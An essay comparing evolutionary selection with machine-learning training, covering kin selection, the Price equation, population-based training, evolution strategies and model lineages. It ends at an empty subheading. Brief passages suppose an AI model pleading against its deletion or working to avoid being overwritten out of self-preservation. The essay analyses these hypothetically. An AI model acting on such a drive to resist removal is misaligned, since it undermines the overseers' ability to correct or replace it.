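# Whether machine learning training reproduces analogues of reproduction, kinship and death

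## What do reproduction, kinship and death do in evolution?

In natural selection, heritable traits become more common when their carriers leave more offspring than others do. This process shaped every mind known before artificial intelligence (AI), all of them in kinds of organism that reproduce, share genes with relatives and die. Many such animals protect their young, favour kin over strangers and flee from danger. AI developers instead adjust the numbers inside a neural network, a large mathematical function, until its outputs score well on some task. But they also copy networks, train new ones to imitate old ones and withdraw old versions from use, and these steps look a little like reproduction, inheritance and death. Whether the steps also have similar effects is an open question, and the answer bears on what motives to expect in an AI model.

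Evolved minds are poor evidence about where motives come from, because they all have a history of reproduction, kinship and death. Crows, wolves and people, for example, all act to preserve themselves. All are fairly intelligent, and all descend from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to breed. This pattern fits equally well with the idea that intelligence brings a wish to survive and the idea that the wish comes entirely from ancestry. Adding more species doesn't help, since every new species has the same kind of history. Care, meaning a disposition to make sacrifices for another's welfare for its own sake and not for an expected return, raises the same problem.

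An AI system without that ancestry could supply the missing case. If it protects its own existence or cares for anyone, its own reproduction and death cannot be the reason. But the comparison fails if training has recreated reproduction, kinship and death in some working form.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things have values because they must keep themselves going, whereas language models produce outputs for other people's purposes and have no motive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources. He adds that language models still absorb human values from the text they learn from. A model could therefore acquire family loyalty or a fear of death without any pressure towards either in its own training, since people have written about both at great length. The rest of his argument assumes that nothing in training acts as natural selection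 does. Once it is clear what natural selection requires, we can check that assumption for each training process.

### The requirements for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out Darwin's scheme as three principles: variation (individuals differ), trait-dependent reproduction (the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce), and inheritance (parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, called this perhaps the most commonly cited summary, though he then offered reformulations of his own.

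Fitness is the number of copies an individual or trait leaves in the next generation, relative to the average. Suppose half a population carries some trait and leaves three offspring each, while the other half leaves two. The average is 2.5, so the carriers' fitness is 1.2, and their share of the population rises from 50 to 60 percent in one generation. Large differences in fitness can change a population very quickly. Lewontin's example is the evening primrose, in which one type of pollen outcompetes another by 2.7 to 1. If nothing opposed this selection, the losing gene would fall to a tenth of its original frequency in 2.3 generations.

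The list does not include genes, scarcity or life, though people associate all three with evolution. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes, provided offspring resemble their parents. Even without scarcity, when two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, their proportions will still change if one divides faster. Lewontin also described experiments in which molecules that were not alive evolved. Strands of RNA copied themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and a mutant strand appeared that resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled in 2.0 minutes and the original in 4.1. Without it, both doubled in one minute, so the mutation gave no advantage.

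So nothing rules out neural networks in advance. But the RNA case also shows that copying alone doesn't prove selection, because the same two strands underwent selection for resistance in one tube and not in the other. Removal alone doesn't prove it either. If a flood drowns half the beetles on an island regardless of their colour, the mix of colours may shift by luck, which biologists call drift, but there has been no selection for colour.

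### Hamilton's rule

Some animals help others in ways that reduce their own number of offspring, although selection ought to eliminate traits with that effect. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, observed that the mathematical models of his day could explain no social behaviour beyond mating and parental care. They could explain parental care only because they measured fitness by the number of adult offspring. He then noted that offspring matter to selection mainly because they are closely related to the parent. An animal's child and full sibling each have a one-half chance of carrying a copy of any given gene in that animal, so selection can favour sacrifice for a sibling as well as for a child.

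Biologists call this kin selection: the spread of a trait because it helps relatives who carry the same trait. Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which a costly helping trait spreads:

r × b > c

Here c is how much reproduction the helper loses, b is how much the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. For example, the helper might lose 1 unit of reproduction and the recipient might gain 3.

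| Recipient | Relatedness (r) | r × b | Does helping spread at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | No |
| Stranger | 0 | 0 | No |

Counting copies of the helping gene shows why. If a helper gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more, each of those three is half as likely as the helper's own offspring to carry the gene, so the gene gains by 1.5 to 1. If the helper did the same for a cousin, the gene would lose, and it would gain only if the cousin raised more than eight extra offspring. In Hamilton's model, nobody would die to save one other person, but everyone would die to save "more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins". Between clones, selection does not oppose helping even when the benefit only equals the helper's loss.

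The rule predicts which traits spread and does not describe a calculation that animals make. Altruism here means behavior that reduces one party's reproduction and increases another's, regardless of motive. The numbers above apply to a simple case in which selection is weak and effects add up. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, a more general version built on statistical regression covers every instance of natural selection, including those where relatedness is zero. People still argue over how much the rule explains because this version is so broad.

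### Relatedness is a comparison

In ordinary speech relatedness is a matter of family trees. In the theory it is a comparison with everyone else: how much likelier than a random member of the population another individual is to carry the same heritable trait. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give the standard formula:

R = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene behind the behaviour, and Q̄ is the same probability for two randomly chosen members of the population. In a very large, well-mixed population, Q̄ is close to zero, so R is almost equal to Q and Hamilton's fractions still apply. If any two members already share the gene half the time, a recipient who shares it with probability one-half has R = 0, the same as a stranger. The recipient would have to share it with probability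 three-quarters for R to reach one-half, the value for an ordinary full sibling.

If every member of a population is an identical copy of every other, both probabilities are 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Such a population need not be especially altruistic, because it has no variation and so no rival trait for helping to displace. Its members will go on treating one another as they already do, whether or not they help, until a mutation or a newcomer introduces a difference. The cells of a single body are also more or less clones, and they make drastic sacrifices for one another. Those sacrifices can evolve because bodies differ and one body's descendants can displace another's.

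*Kinship underlies costly cooperation in Mosuo villages* notes that relatedness can also fall below zero, when two individuals are less alike than either is to the local group. Krupp and Maciejewski give the example of an animal whose neighbours share its gene with probability 0.8 and an outsider who does not carry the gene. Relative to those neighbours, the outsider's relatedness to the animal is −4. Selection can then favour harming the outsider even if the animal loses nearly four times as much fitness as the outsider does, because the neighbours gain from the reduced competition. A process that faithfully reproduced kin selection would therefore not necessarily produce benign behaviour.

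### How help reaches relatives

A gene for helping spreads only if the help tends to go to other carriers of the gene. One way is kin recognition, the ability to tell relatives from others and treat them differently. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, drew his best evidence from seabirds. Herring gulls accept strange chicks placed among their own for the first two or three days after hatching, but drive them away by the end of the first week. Chicks begin to wander between nests at about that age, so a parent that fed every chick nearby would risk feeding unrelated ones. Ground-nesting sooty terns learn to recognize their young within four days. Noddies, which are terns that nest in trees, never do, presumably because a chick in a tree stays where it is.

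Individuals don't need to recognise their kin where offspring stay near their birthplace, because their neighbours tend to be relatives anyway. Hamilton expected generous traits to be most common in populations with this limited dispersal, also called population viscosity. But neighbours who stay put also compete for the same food and nest sites. Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, model a population divided into patches with n breeders in each. If every individual leaves home with the same fixed probability, the effects of relatedness and competition cancel exactly. Helping then spreads only when the helper loses less than 1/n of the benefit it provides, or a tenth for ten breeders, whatever the probability of leaving. The effects no longer cancel if individuals leave crowded patches more readily than empty ones, because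 the extra survivors then move away instead of displacing their kin. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, helping evolves only if individuals are more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with. Both recognition and limited dispersal contributed to parental feeding in a simulation by Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*.

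Helping could also evolve without kinship. Hamilton imagined a gene, or a tight cluster of them, that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them perceive the mark in others, and makes them help whoever bears it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard, and such genes are now called greenbeards. As *Selfish genetic elements* explains, the idea shows that sharing the gene behind the behaviour matters, not similarity across the genome. Greenbeards are vulnerable to cheats that have the mark but do not help. Still, biologists have found candidates. In the red fire ant, workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, report a gene that makes yeast cells stick together in acid. It slows their growth in ordinary conditions but protects the clump under stress. In an even mixture, carriers made up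 more than 80 percent of the clumped cells after 36 hours and less than 20 percent of the free-floating ones. When non-carriers started at about 1 percent of the population, acid reduced their share further.

### What death adds

Mortality is not among Lewontin's principles, and the bacteria in the broth evolve without it. What it changes is which traits pay.

Most plainly, it rewards staying alive until one has bred. An animal that dies young leaves no descendants, so any heritable habit of avoiding predators, cold or poison has an advantage. But survival earns this advantage only through the reproduction that follows. Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, sets out the mathematics that Hamilton published on the point in 1966. The strength of selection on a small change in the risk of death at age a is

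(1/T) × ∫ₐ^∞ l(x) b(x) e^(−gx) dx

where l(x) is the fraction of newborns still alive at age x, b(x) is their fertility at that age, g is the growth rate of the population and T is the length of a generation. The integral adds up the reproduction still to come. Up to the age of first breeding it equals 1, its maximum, because everything lies ahead. It shrinks through the breeding years and reaches zero once the last offspring is born.

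Selection therefore weakens with age, partly because few individuals survive to old age. If four in five survive each year, only about 11 percent of newborns reach the age of ten, and a mutation that acts at ten has no effect on the rest. In a growing population, an offspring born late in a parent's life is also a smaller share of the whole than one born early. The biologist Peter Medawar applied the same reasoning to Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder. *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* recounts that the disease typically strikes during or after the childbearing years, so selection does not remove it. Giaimo notes, however, that some alternative measures of the force of selection do not fall steadily with age.

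Some animals give up survival altogether and breed only once. Fisher and Salguero-Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, count about 5,000 such species, some 0.5 percent of those with names. In certain small Australian marsupials, the males stop eating and sleeping to keep mating, their immune systems collapse, and every male in the population is dead by eleven and a half months. Where females also breed only once, comparisons between related species suggest the cause is a poor chance of surviving to breed again, for instance after a dangerous migration. Hamilton discussed how long moths live after breeding. Camouflaged moths die soon afterwards, which gives predators fewer chances to learn their disguise. Moths with warning colours live on and can teach predators to avoid their neighbours. In both kinds, the length of life after breeding fits the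 interests of relatives.

Selection favours self-preservation only to the extent that reproduction depends on it, so we should not expect everything that dies to fear death. Because every body eventually dies, a gene lasts only by getting into new bodies, through the offspring of its carrier or of its carrier's relatives. Selection therefore favours investment in the young, which takes an elaborate form in the long parental care of birds and mammals.

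### Fitness and the drives that serve it

An animal can have these traits without desiring fitness. Selection produces mechanisms that respond to things the animal can detect. Heylighen calls these mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, a founder of evolutionary epistemology. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned, so its sense of taste stands in for the selection that would otherwise have removed the animal. Hunger, fear and attachment to young work in the same way.

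Such stand-ins are rough. Herring gulls will brood crude imitation eggs if the shape and colour are about right. Emperor penguins that have lost a chick try eagerly to foster someone else's, which Hamilton listed among the facts that fitted his theory badly. The drive to care responds to the egg or the chick, not to the genes inside it. This is also how a process that selects only for copies of genes can produce care in the full sense. A parent who loves a child wants the child to do well. Kin selection may explain why such parents exist, even though spreading their genes is no part of what they want. The yeast cells are the reverse case, since they are altruistic by the biologists' definition but have no motives.

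Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), drawing a parallel with machine learning in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, attribute an animal's behaviour to both evolution and learning. Over generations, evolution shapes what the brain finds rewarding, and the animal learns to pursue those rewards within its lifetime. The rewards repeatedly stop matching fitness, because other animals evolve too and the environment changes with them. In AI, an engineer supplies the reward, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) emphasises, so a trained system can pursue a goal that did not arise through survival and reproduction.

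### How developers train a model

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of a great many numbers called weights, which training adjusts and which determine the network's behaviour. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, has billions of them. The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. The training program measures how far the network's output falls short, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step that way:

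new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

Gradient descent needs only one network, which it changes gradually over a vast number of steps. In neuroevolution, a program instead makes copies of a network with random changes to the weights, and only some of those copies are copied again.

In reinforcement learning the network, now called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a reward, a number that rates its performance. Its policy is its rule for picking actions. Training changes the weights so that the policy collects more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are bounded runs such as single games. The environment is reset after each episode, but the agent's weights carry over to the next one.

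A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Developers can return to it, run it on many machines at once or use it as the starting point for another model. In distillation, they train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can have a different size or design and doesn't need to contain any of the teacher's weights.

### Three tests

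Words like "offspring" and "death" come easily in describing these procedures, and they can smuggle in a conclusion. Three tests guard against that. They apply to any training process:

1. Does the process copy models or remove them?
2. Does the copying or removal depend on how a model treats its relatives, or on how it guards its own survival?
3. Do the resulting models actually show the matching disposition, by helping relatives or resisting removal?

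Herring gulls pass all three tests. They breed and die, adults that fed strangers' chicks would leave fewer young, and by the end of the first week they drive strangers off. The beetles in the flood pass only the first test. A developer who deletes every model that scores poorly in arithmetic also removes models and selects among them, but the selection is for arithmetic, unless a model's loyalties or its efforts to survive affect its score. A model can pass the third test without passing the second. For example, a language model that pleads against its own deletion may have learned to do so from novels.

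## Does training select among models that reproduce and die out?

Gradient descent involves no natural selection among networks, because it adjusts a single network instead of copying some networks more than others or replacing one with another. Each step changes the network slightly, much as learning something slightly changes an animal.

Evolutionary mathematics still applies inside that network, because its possible behaviours become more or less likely depending on how well they do. Some other training methods do keep a population of networks and replace the worst with copies of the best. These networks have real family trees, and the traits that matter are the ones that get a network copied.

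### Selection among behaviours

A policy gives each available action a probability. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that bring high reward and lowers the rest. In an idealised version of the update, the program multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p(a) = p(a) × e^(η r(a)) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all actions)

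Here r(a) is the reward for action a, and η is the step size. Suppose two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 each have a probability of 0.5, and η is ln 2. The program multiplies the first probability by 2 and the second by 1, which gives 1.0 and 0.5. It then divides each by their total, 1.5, to get 2/3 and 1/3. A second update gives 4/5 and 1/5, and after ten updates the better action has a probability above 0.999.

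Fitness works the same way. The average multiplier in the first update is 1.5, so the better action has a fitness of 2 ÷ 1.5, or 4/3, and its share grows by that factor. For small steps the rule becomes

change in p(a) ≈ η × p(a) × (r(a) − average reward)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to follow the shares of competing types in a population. In training, the types are actions and the population is the policy of one agent. An action that gets less reward than average becomes rare, but the agent remains.

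Language models learn in a similar way. They first train by predicting the next word of existing text, and each update makes the word that actually follows more probable at the expense of the others. Later stages often use reinforcement learning. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a mainstream method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. The model writes several answers to one question, a program scores them, and training makes each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The answers compete, and their success is relative, as fitness is, but a single model wrote all eight and persists after the update.

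Selection tends to reduce variation, including variation in a model's behaviour. When the answers a model already favours keep scoring above average, training concentrates its output on them, which researchers call entropy collapse. Ba and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on school mathematics problems and tested them on a range of tasks. GRPO improved first-try accuracy on average, but in 15 of 18 comparisons the trained model was less likely than the original to find a right answer in 16 or 32 tries.

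The replicator equation fits best when a policy is just a table of actions, each with its own probability. In a neural network, actions share weights, so rewarding one behaviour also shifts others that nobody scored. Training can therefore produce a disposition that was never itself rewarded.

### How far the equivalences go

Economists noticed the connection between learning and evolution well before language models existed. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, studied players who repeat a game and learn by trial and error. In the simplest rules of this kind, a player moves the probability of the action just taken part of the way towards 1, and moves it further after a larger payoff. How fast an action's probability grows depends on how often the player takes it and the size of its payoff. The expected change again follows the replicator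 equation. Börgers and Sarin proved that their model converges to this equation as the steps become very small and frequent, and they offered the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

In a working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin show that when the conditions for this match fail, players also show probability matching, a tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often they succeed. Ianni (2011) notes that a model of the type they studied doesn't guarantee that players learn the equilibrium action, even in games where every other action has a lower payoff. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, extended several properties of the replicator equation to a wider family of learning rules. For example, strategies that are worse than some alternative whatever the opponents do still die out. All these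 results concern the habits of a fixed set of players, who neither reproduce nor die.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) derives gradient descent from mutation and selection. Its procedure adds a small random number to each weight of one network and measures the loss, or error. If the loss has not risen, the program keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen by ΔU, the program keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise restores the old weights. The mutations are random, but those the program keeps lower the loss slightly more often than they raise it. When mutations are very small, the weights move as they would under gradient descent with step size βσ²/2, plus random noise, where σ is the typical size of a mutation.

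Whitelam and colleagues checked the result on a network with 7,489 weights and biases that was learning to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 100 separately mutated networks was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. So a process can involve mutation and selection and still do only what gradient descent does. This does not show that gradient descent has everything evolution has. The proof needs only one network, and Whitelam and colleagues write that "a population of individuals is not required". It also fails for large mutations and does not cover populations whose members communicate.

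That last exclusion matters most for care, because kin selection needs individuals whose actions change how many copies other individuals leave. When mutations are kept or rejected in a single network, there are no other individuals for it to help. The equivalence therefore covers how evolution improves performance on a fixed task, but not how it made animals look after their relatives.

### Population-based training

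Developers of neural networks must choose hyperparameters, settings such as the step size that gradient descent does not adjust by itself. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, automated the choice by training many networks at once. Each network with its own hyperparameters is a worker, and the algorithm puts every worker through the same cycle:

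1. Step: the worker takes a step of gradient descent with its current hyperparameters.
2. Eval: the program measures how well the worker now performs, for instance by its rewards in the last ten episodes.
3. Ready: once the worker has trained for long enough since its last change, it becomes eligible for comparison with the rest. In the reinforcement-learning experiments this took between one and ten million of the agent's steps.
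4. Exploit: the program ranks the population. If the worker is in the bottom 20 percent, the program overwrites its weights and hyperparameters with those of a worker drawn at random from the top 20 percent. This variant of the step is called truncation selection.
5. Explore: the program multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, at random, and the worker goes back to training.

All three of Lewontin's principles hold here. The workers vary, the better ones leave more copies, and the copies resemble their parents. The resemblance is closer than in animals, which do not pass on what they learn through their genes, because a copy also starts with every weight its parent has learned. The paper compares the method with "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a naturalist who held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. The number of workers never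 changes, so birth and death are a single event in which a copy of a better network replaces a worse one.

Jaderberg and colleagues drew some of their runs as phylogenetic trees, the diagrams biologists use to show the descent of species. By the end of a run, every network descended from a single starting network. They explain that this had to happen eventually, because copying can remove a founding line but cannot create one, but several large branches lasted a long time before one replaced the others.

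The method worked well by the standards of its day. Jaderberg and colleagues used it to train 40 workers on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game levels, and compared them with 40 workers that had random hyperparameters and no copying. Average performance over 15 levels was 106 percent of the human score with the method and 93 percent without it. On a level where the agent must remember the location of a goal in a maze, the figures were 149 and 114 percent. Part of the gain came from other workers quickly copying the weights of one that happened to explore a level well.

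Selection in population based training favors immediate gains over later ones. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, showed the effect on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Reducing the step size gives an immediate boost but slows later learning. Workers that reduced it early won their comparisons, and the population ended up with 71.7 percent accuracy, against 76.6 percent for a schedule that people had tuned by hand. Dalibard and Jaderberg raised the population's accuracy to 76.5 percent by splitting it into groups. A network's fitness in the "parent" groups depended on how fast its weights improved when they continued training with a "child" group's settings. This selects networks for the success of their descendants, roughly as evolution does with parents. But the networks could help their descendants only by having good weights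 to pass on. Under the original method, a trait does badly if it lowers a network's score now and brings a benefit only after the next comparison, and many kinds of helping would fit that description.

### Which traits spread

The Price equation gives the exact change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

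Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, z̄ is the population's average, and w is fitness, scaled to average 1. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their copies, weighted by each parent's number of copies. Frank stresses that the equation only describes change. It requires no assumptions about genes or life, so it applies to workers as well as to beetles.

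In a hypothetical population of ten workers, the value of a trait rises in steps of 0.1, from 0.1 in the lowest scorer to 1.0 in the highest. The program replaces the two lowest scorers with one copy of each of the two highest.

| Workers | Trait values | Networks each leaves in the next round (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom two | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Middle six | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1 |
| Top two | 0.9 and 1.0 | 2 |

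The replacement raises the sum of the trait values from 5.5 to 7.1, so the mean rises from 0.55 to 0.71. That difference of 0.16 is the covariance. The last term is zero because the copies are exact. It stays zero on average if the program then multiplies the trait by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, since those factors average 1.

If the trait is unrelated to the score, the workers that the program removes have, on average, as much of it as the workers it copies. The expected covariance is then zero, and so is the expected change in the trait's mean. Copying therefore will not, on average, spread care for other workers or fear of removal unless that trait raises the score.

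It is hard to see how the benefit b and cost c in Hamilton's rule could have arisen in the DeepMind Lab experiments. Each worker played alone, so it could neither help nor harm another, and its play affected the overwriting only through its score. Population-based training can also run in social dilemmas, games in which one agent's choices change another's score, and there the covariance need not be zero.

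A trait can spread widely by chance even when the expected change in its frequency is zero. If one of ten workers has a trait that does not affect its score, there is about a one-in-ten chance that this worker becomes the ancestor of the whole final population. Every network might then have the trait, although nothing selected for it. Useless traits can also spread alongside useful ones, because the program copies whole networks. A disposition found in all the survivors is therefore weak evidence of selection for that disposition. Repeated runs from different starting networks would give better evidence, because chance would not consistently favor the same disposition.

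Frank also uses the equation to connect populations with gradient descent. As the members of a population become more alike, the equation approaches a rule for updating a single set of weights. But a population can move only in directions in which its members already differ, so a trait that no member has cannot spread until a mutation produces it. Gradient descent doesn't need this variation because it computes the slope in every direction at once. If caring behaviour earned reward, gradient descent could build it up from a slight tendency in a single network that has no relatives.

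### Evolved rewards in capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a system with two levels, like evolution and learning in animals. The system's agents played capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two tried to carry each other's flag home, and players could "tag" opponents to send them back to their own base.

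A win or loss after five minutes gives an agent very little to learn from, and agents that received only this signal learned nothing. Each of the 30 agents in the main experiment therefore had an internal reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent, being tagged, or seeing a teammate capture the flag. Reinforcement learning trained each agent to collect its own internal reward, while population-based training adjusted the rewards themselves. The program periodically compared two agents' estimated chances of winning, and the agent with the lower chance received the other's weights, hyperparameters and internal rewards. Each inherited value then had a 5 percent chance of being raised or lowered by 20 percent.

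The agents eventually won more often than strong human players, and evolving the rewards seems to have helped. In a test where two players fetched flags without opponents, agents with evolved rewards averaged 23 flags, while similar agents with the game's standard points averaged 14. Early in training, the agents got a large reward for picking up the flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. The agents defended their home base more often towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty.

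DeepMind, which did the work, was only partly right to say that this allowed agents to generate their own internal goals. Selection could make a drive stronger or weaker but could not create or reverse one, because the designers chose the 13 events and decided which were good and which were bad. An agent started with a random reward size between 0.1 and 10 for each event, but the sign was fixed, and multiplying by 0.8 or 1.2 can never turn a penalty into a reward.

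Among the 13 rewards, the penalty for being tagged resembles a fear of death, and the reward for a teammate's capture resembles care. The designers supplied both. The published curves cover only three other rewards, so we don't know whether selection strengthened these two.

There is also little reason to think the system favoured relatives. A teammate's success helps to win the game whether or not the teammate shares a recent ancestor with the agent, so an agent that helped only its kin would lose games. Selection would not favour going easy on a related opponent either, because in a contest between two teams one side's gain is the other's loss. The benefit therefore roughly equals the cost, and Hamilton's rule is not satisfied for any relatedness below 1. The program estimated win probabilities as if each team consisted of two copies of the same agent, but it calculated them by adding individual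 ratings from games in mixed teams, so special cooperation between copies gave no extra advantage.

### Evolution strategies for language models

Population-based methods for language models are still mainly a research topic. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe current methods of adapting these models after initial training as exclusively gradient-based. Their paper is part of a revival of evolution strategies, an old family of methods that test random changes to a model's weights. Other researchers use evolutionary search to improve prompts or to merge existing models into new ones.

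Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, started the revival by applying the method to every weight of models with billions of them. In each round the program makes 30 versions of the model, each with different random noise added to its weights, and scores them all on a task. It standardises the scores so that they average zero, and then updates the original:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × noise)

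Here α is the step size. The update moves the weights towards noise that came with an above-average score and away from noise that came with a below-average one. Because the standardised scores average zero, the average in this formula is exactly the covariance between score and noise. Each round therefore applies the covariance part of the Price equation to every weight.

This is an unusual kind of selection, because no version survives the round and all 30 contribute, positively or negatively, to one successor. The versions hardly exist as separate models. To save memory, the program adds the noise to the weights in place, scores the result, and then subtracts the same noise. The versions also have no close relatives within their round. All 30 differ from their common parent by independent noise, so none is more like one sibling than another, and their relatedness, measured against the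 rest of the round, is no higher than that of strangers.

The method's performance is in dispute. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The method raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with three billion weights from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while the best reinforcement-learning method reached 32.5 percent. Only 30 versions of the model were needed, which was surprising because earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. One explanation Qiu and colleagues gave, according to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), is that a language model can learn a new task by changing in relatively few directions.

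Abdi and colleagues then compared the method with GRPO on four tasks and two smaller models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases, usually by about four points or less. Its largest lead was on Countdown with a small Llama model, where it scored 37.6 percent and evolution strategies scored 15.2. Qiu and colleagues had reported a similar 16.8 percent for evolution strategies on that model, but at most 14.5 for GRPO. The two groups' results for this model therefore differ mainly in GRPO's score, perhaps because they implemented or tuned it differently.

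Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged older abilities. As training on Countdown went on, accuracy on a test of common sense fell by about 10 percent from its best level, whereas it stayed stable under GRPO. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. Random movement on that scale gives traits that don't affect the score more chances to change by accident. But Ba and colleagues found that most of the movement has little effect on what a model does, and they attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets. In their tests, evolution strategies improved first-try accuracy by less than GRPO, but did better when the model had 16 or 32 tries. They also found that larger models need smaller populations, which makes the method more practical for the models people use.

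### Applying the three tests

| Process | Does it copy or remove models? | Does this depend on how a model treats relatives or guards its survival? | Does the matching disposition appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | No, it changes one model | No | No selection among models to produce it |
| Population-based training on solo tasks | Yes | No, only on the score | The experiments measured only performance |
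| Capture the flag | Yes | Only if helping a teammate or avoiding tags wins games | Agents had rewards of this kind, but the designers supplied them |
| Evolution strategies | Yes, for one round at a time | No, only on the score | The experiments measured accuracy and forgetting |

Developers also select in less formal ways. They may run the same training several times and keep the best result, or go back to an earlier checkpoint when a later one does worse. Companies withdraw released models and build on others. The second test applies the same way to all these choices.

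A model that understood how its training works might try to score well because it wants to avoid being overwritten. If that wish made it try harder and score higher, selection would favour the wish. But another model might score just as well because it likes solving puzzles, and a third because it has learned the right habits without wanting anything. Models with equal scores are equally likely to be copied, so selection on the score alone would not favour the model that fears removal over the other two.

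## What do copied and distilled models inherit?

Population-based training overwrites one network with a copy of another. Language-model developers rarely do this, but they constantly make new models from old ones, using four main methods that pass on different things.

| Method | What passes on | What varies | Closest biological process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Every weight | Nothing in the weights | Cloning without mutation |
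| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, as a starting point | Whatever the new training changes | Asexual reproduction, but with directed mutations |
| Merging | A combination of the parents' weights | The choice of parents and their proportions | Sexual reproduction, but often with blending |
| Distillation | Behaviour that shows in the teacher's outputs | The weights, and sometimes the whole design | Teaching |

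Companies make exact copies of a model to serve many users at once. Bacteria also multiply by copying themselves, but occasional errors in copying their genes create new variation. Copying a file of weights introduces practically no errors, so two running copies of a model differ only in the text they receive and in the random draws that pick each word.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. The new model has a single parent, so repeated fine-tuning produces a family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines such a tree as having one original model at the root and exactly one parent for every other model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied family ties among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them.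 One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members in five generations.

Laufer and colleagues compared models on Hugging Face using developers' descriptions of them, such as licence, language and task. Related models resembled one another more than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If a parent has 100 traits and each child changes ten at random, parent and child differ in ten traits and two siblings differ in nearly twenty. Siblings can be closer to each other only if their changes tend to go the same way. For example, children of multilingual models often listed only English. Because the comparison used developers' descriptions, the result concerns what developers want from a new model more than what is in its weights.

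Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight with its counterpart. Laufer and colleagues compare it to sexual reproduction and find it considerably rarer than the other methods. The comparison is loose, because a human child receives intact genes from each parent and can pass them on intact, while averaging blends the parents' weights. If one parent model has a weight of 0.2 and the other has 0.8, the merged model has 0.5 and cannot pass on either original value. Averaging random pairs of unrelated models would halve the variance of each weight in every generation, so selection would have less and less variation to act on. Averaging also tends to fail unless the parents share a recent ancestor, because weights in the same position in two separately trained networks rarely have the same function.

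In distillation, a student model learns from text generated by a teacher model, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Developers often train the student from the same base model as the teacher, so the two are related through the weights they started from as well as through imitation.

### Traits in a teacher's outputs

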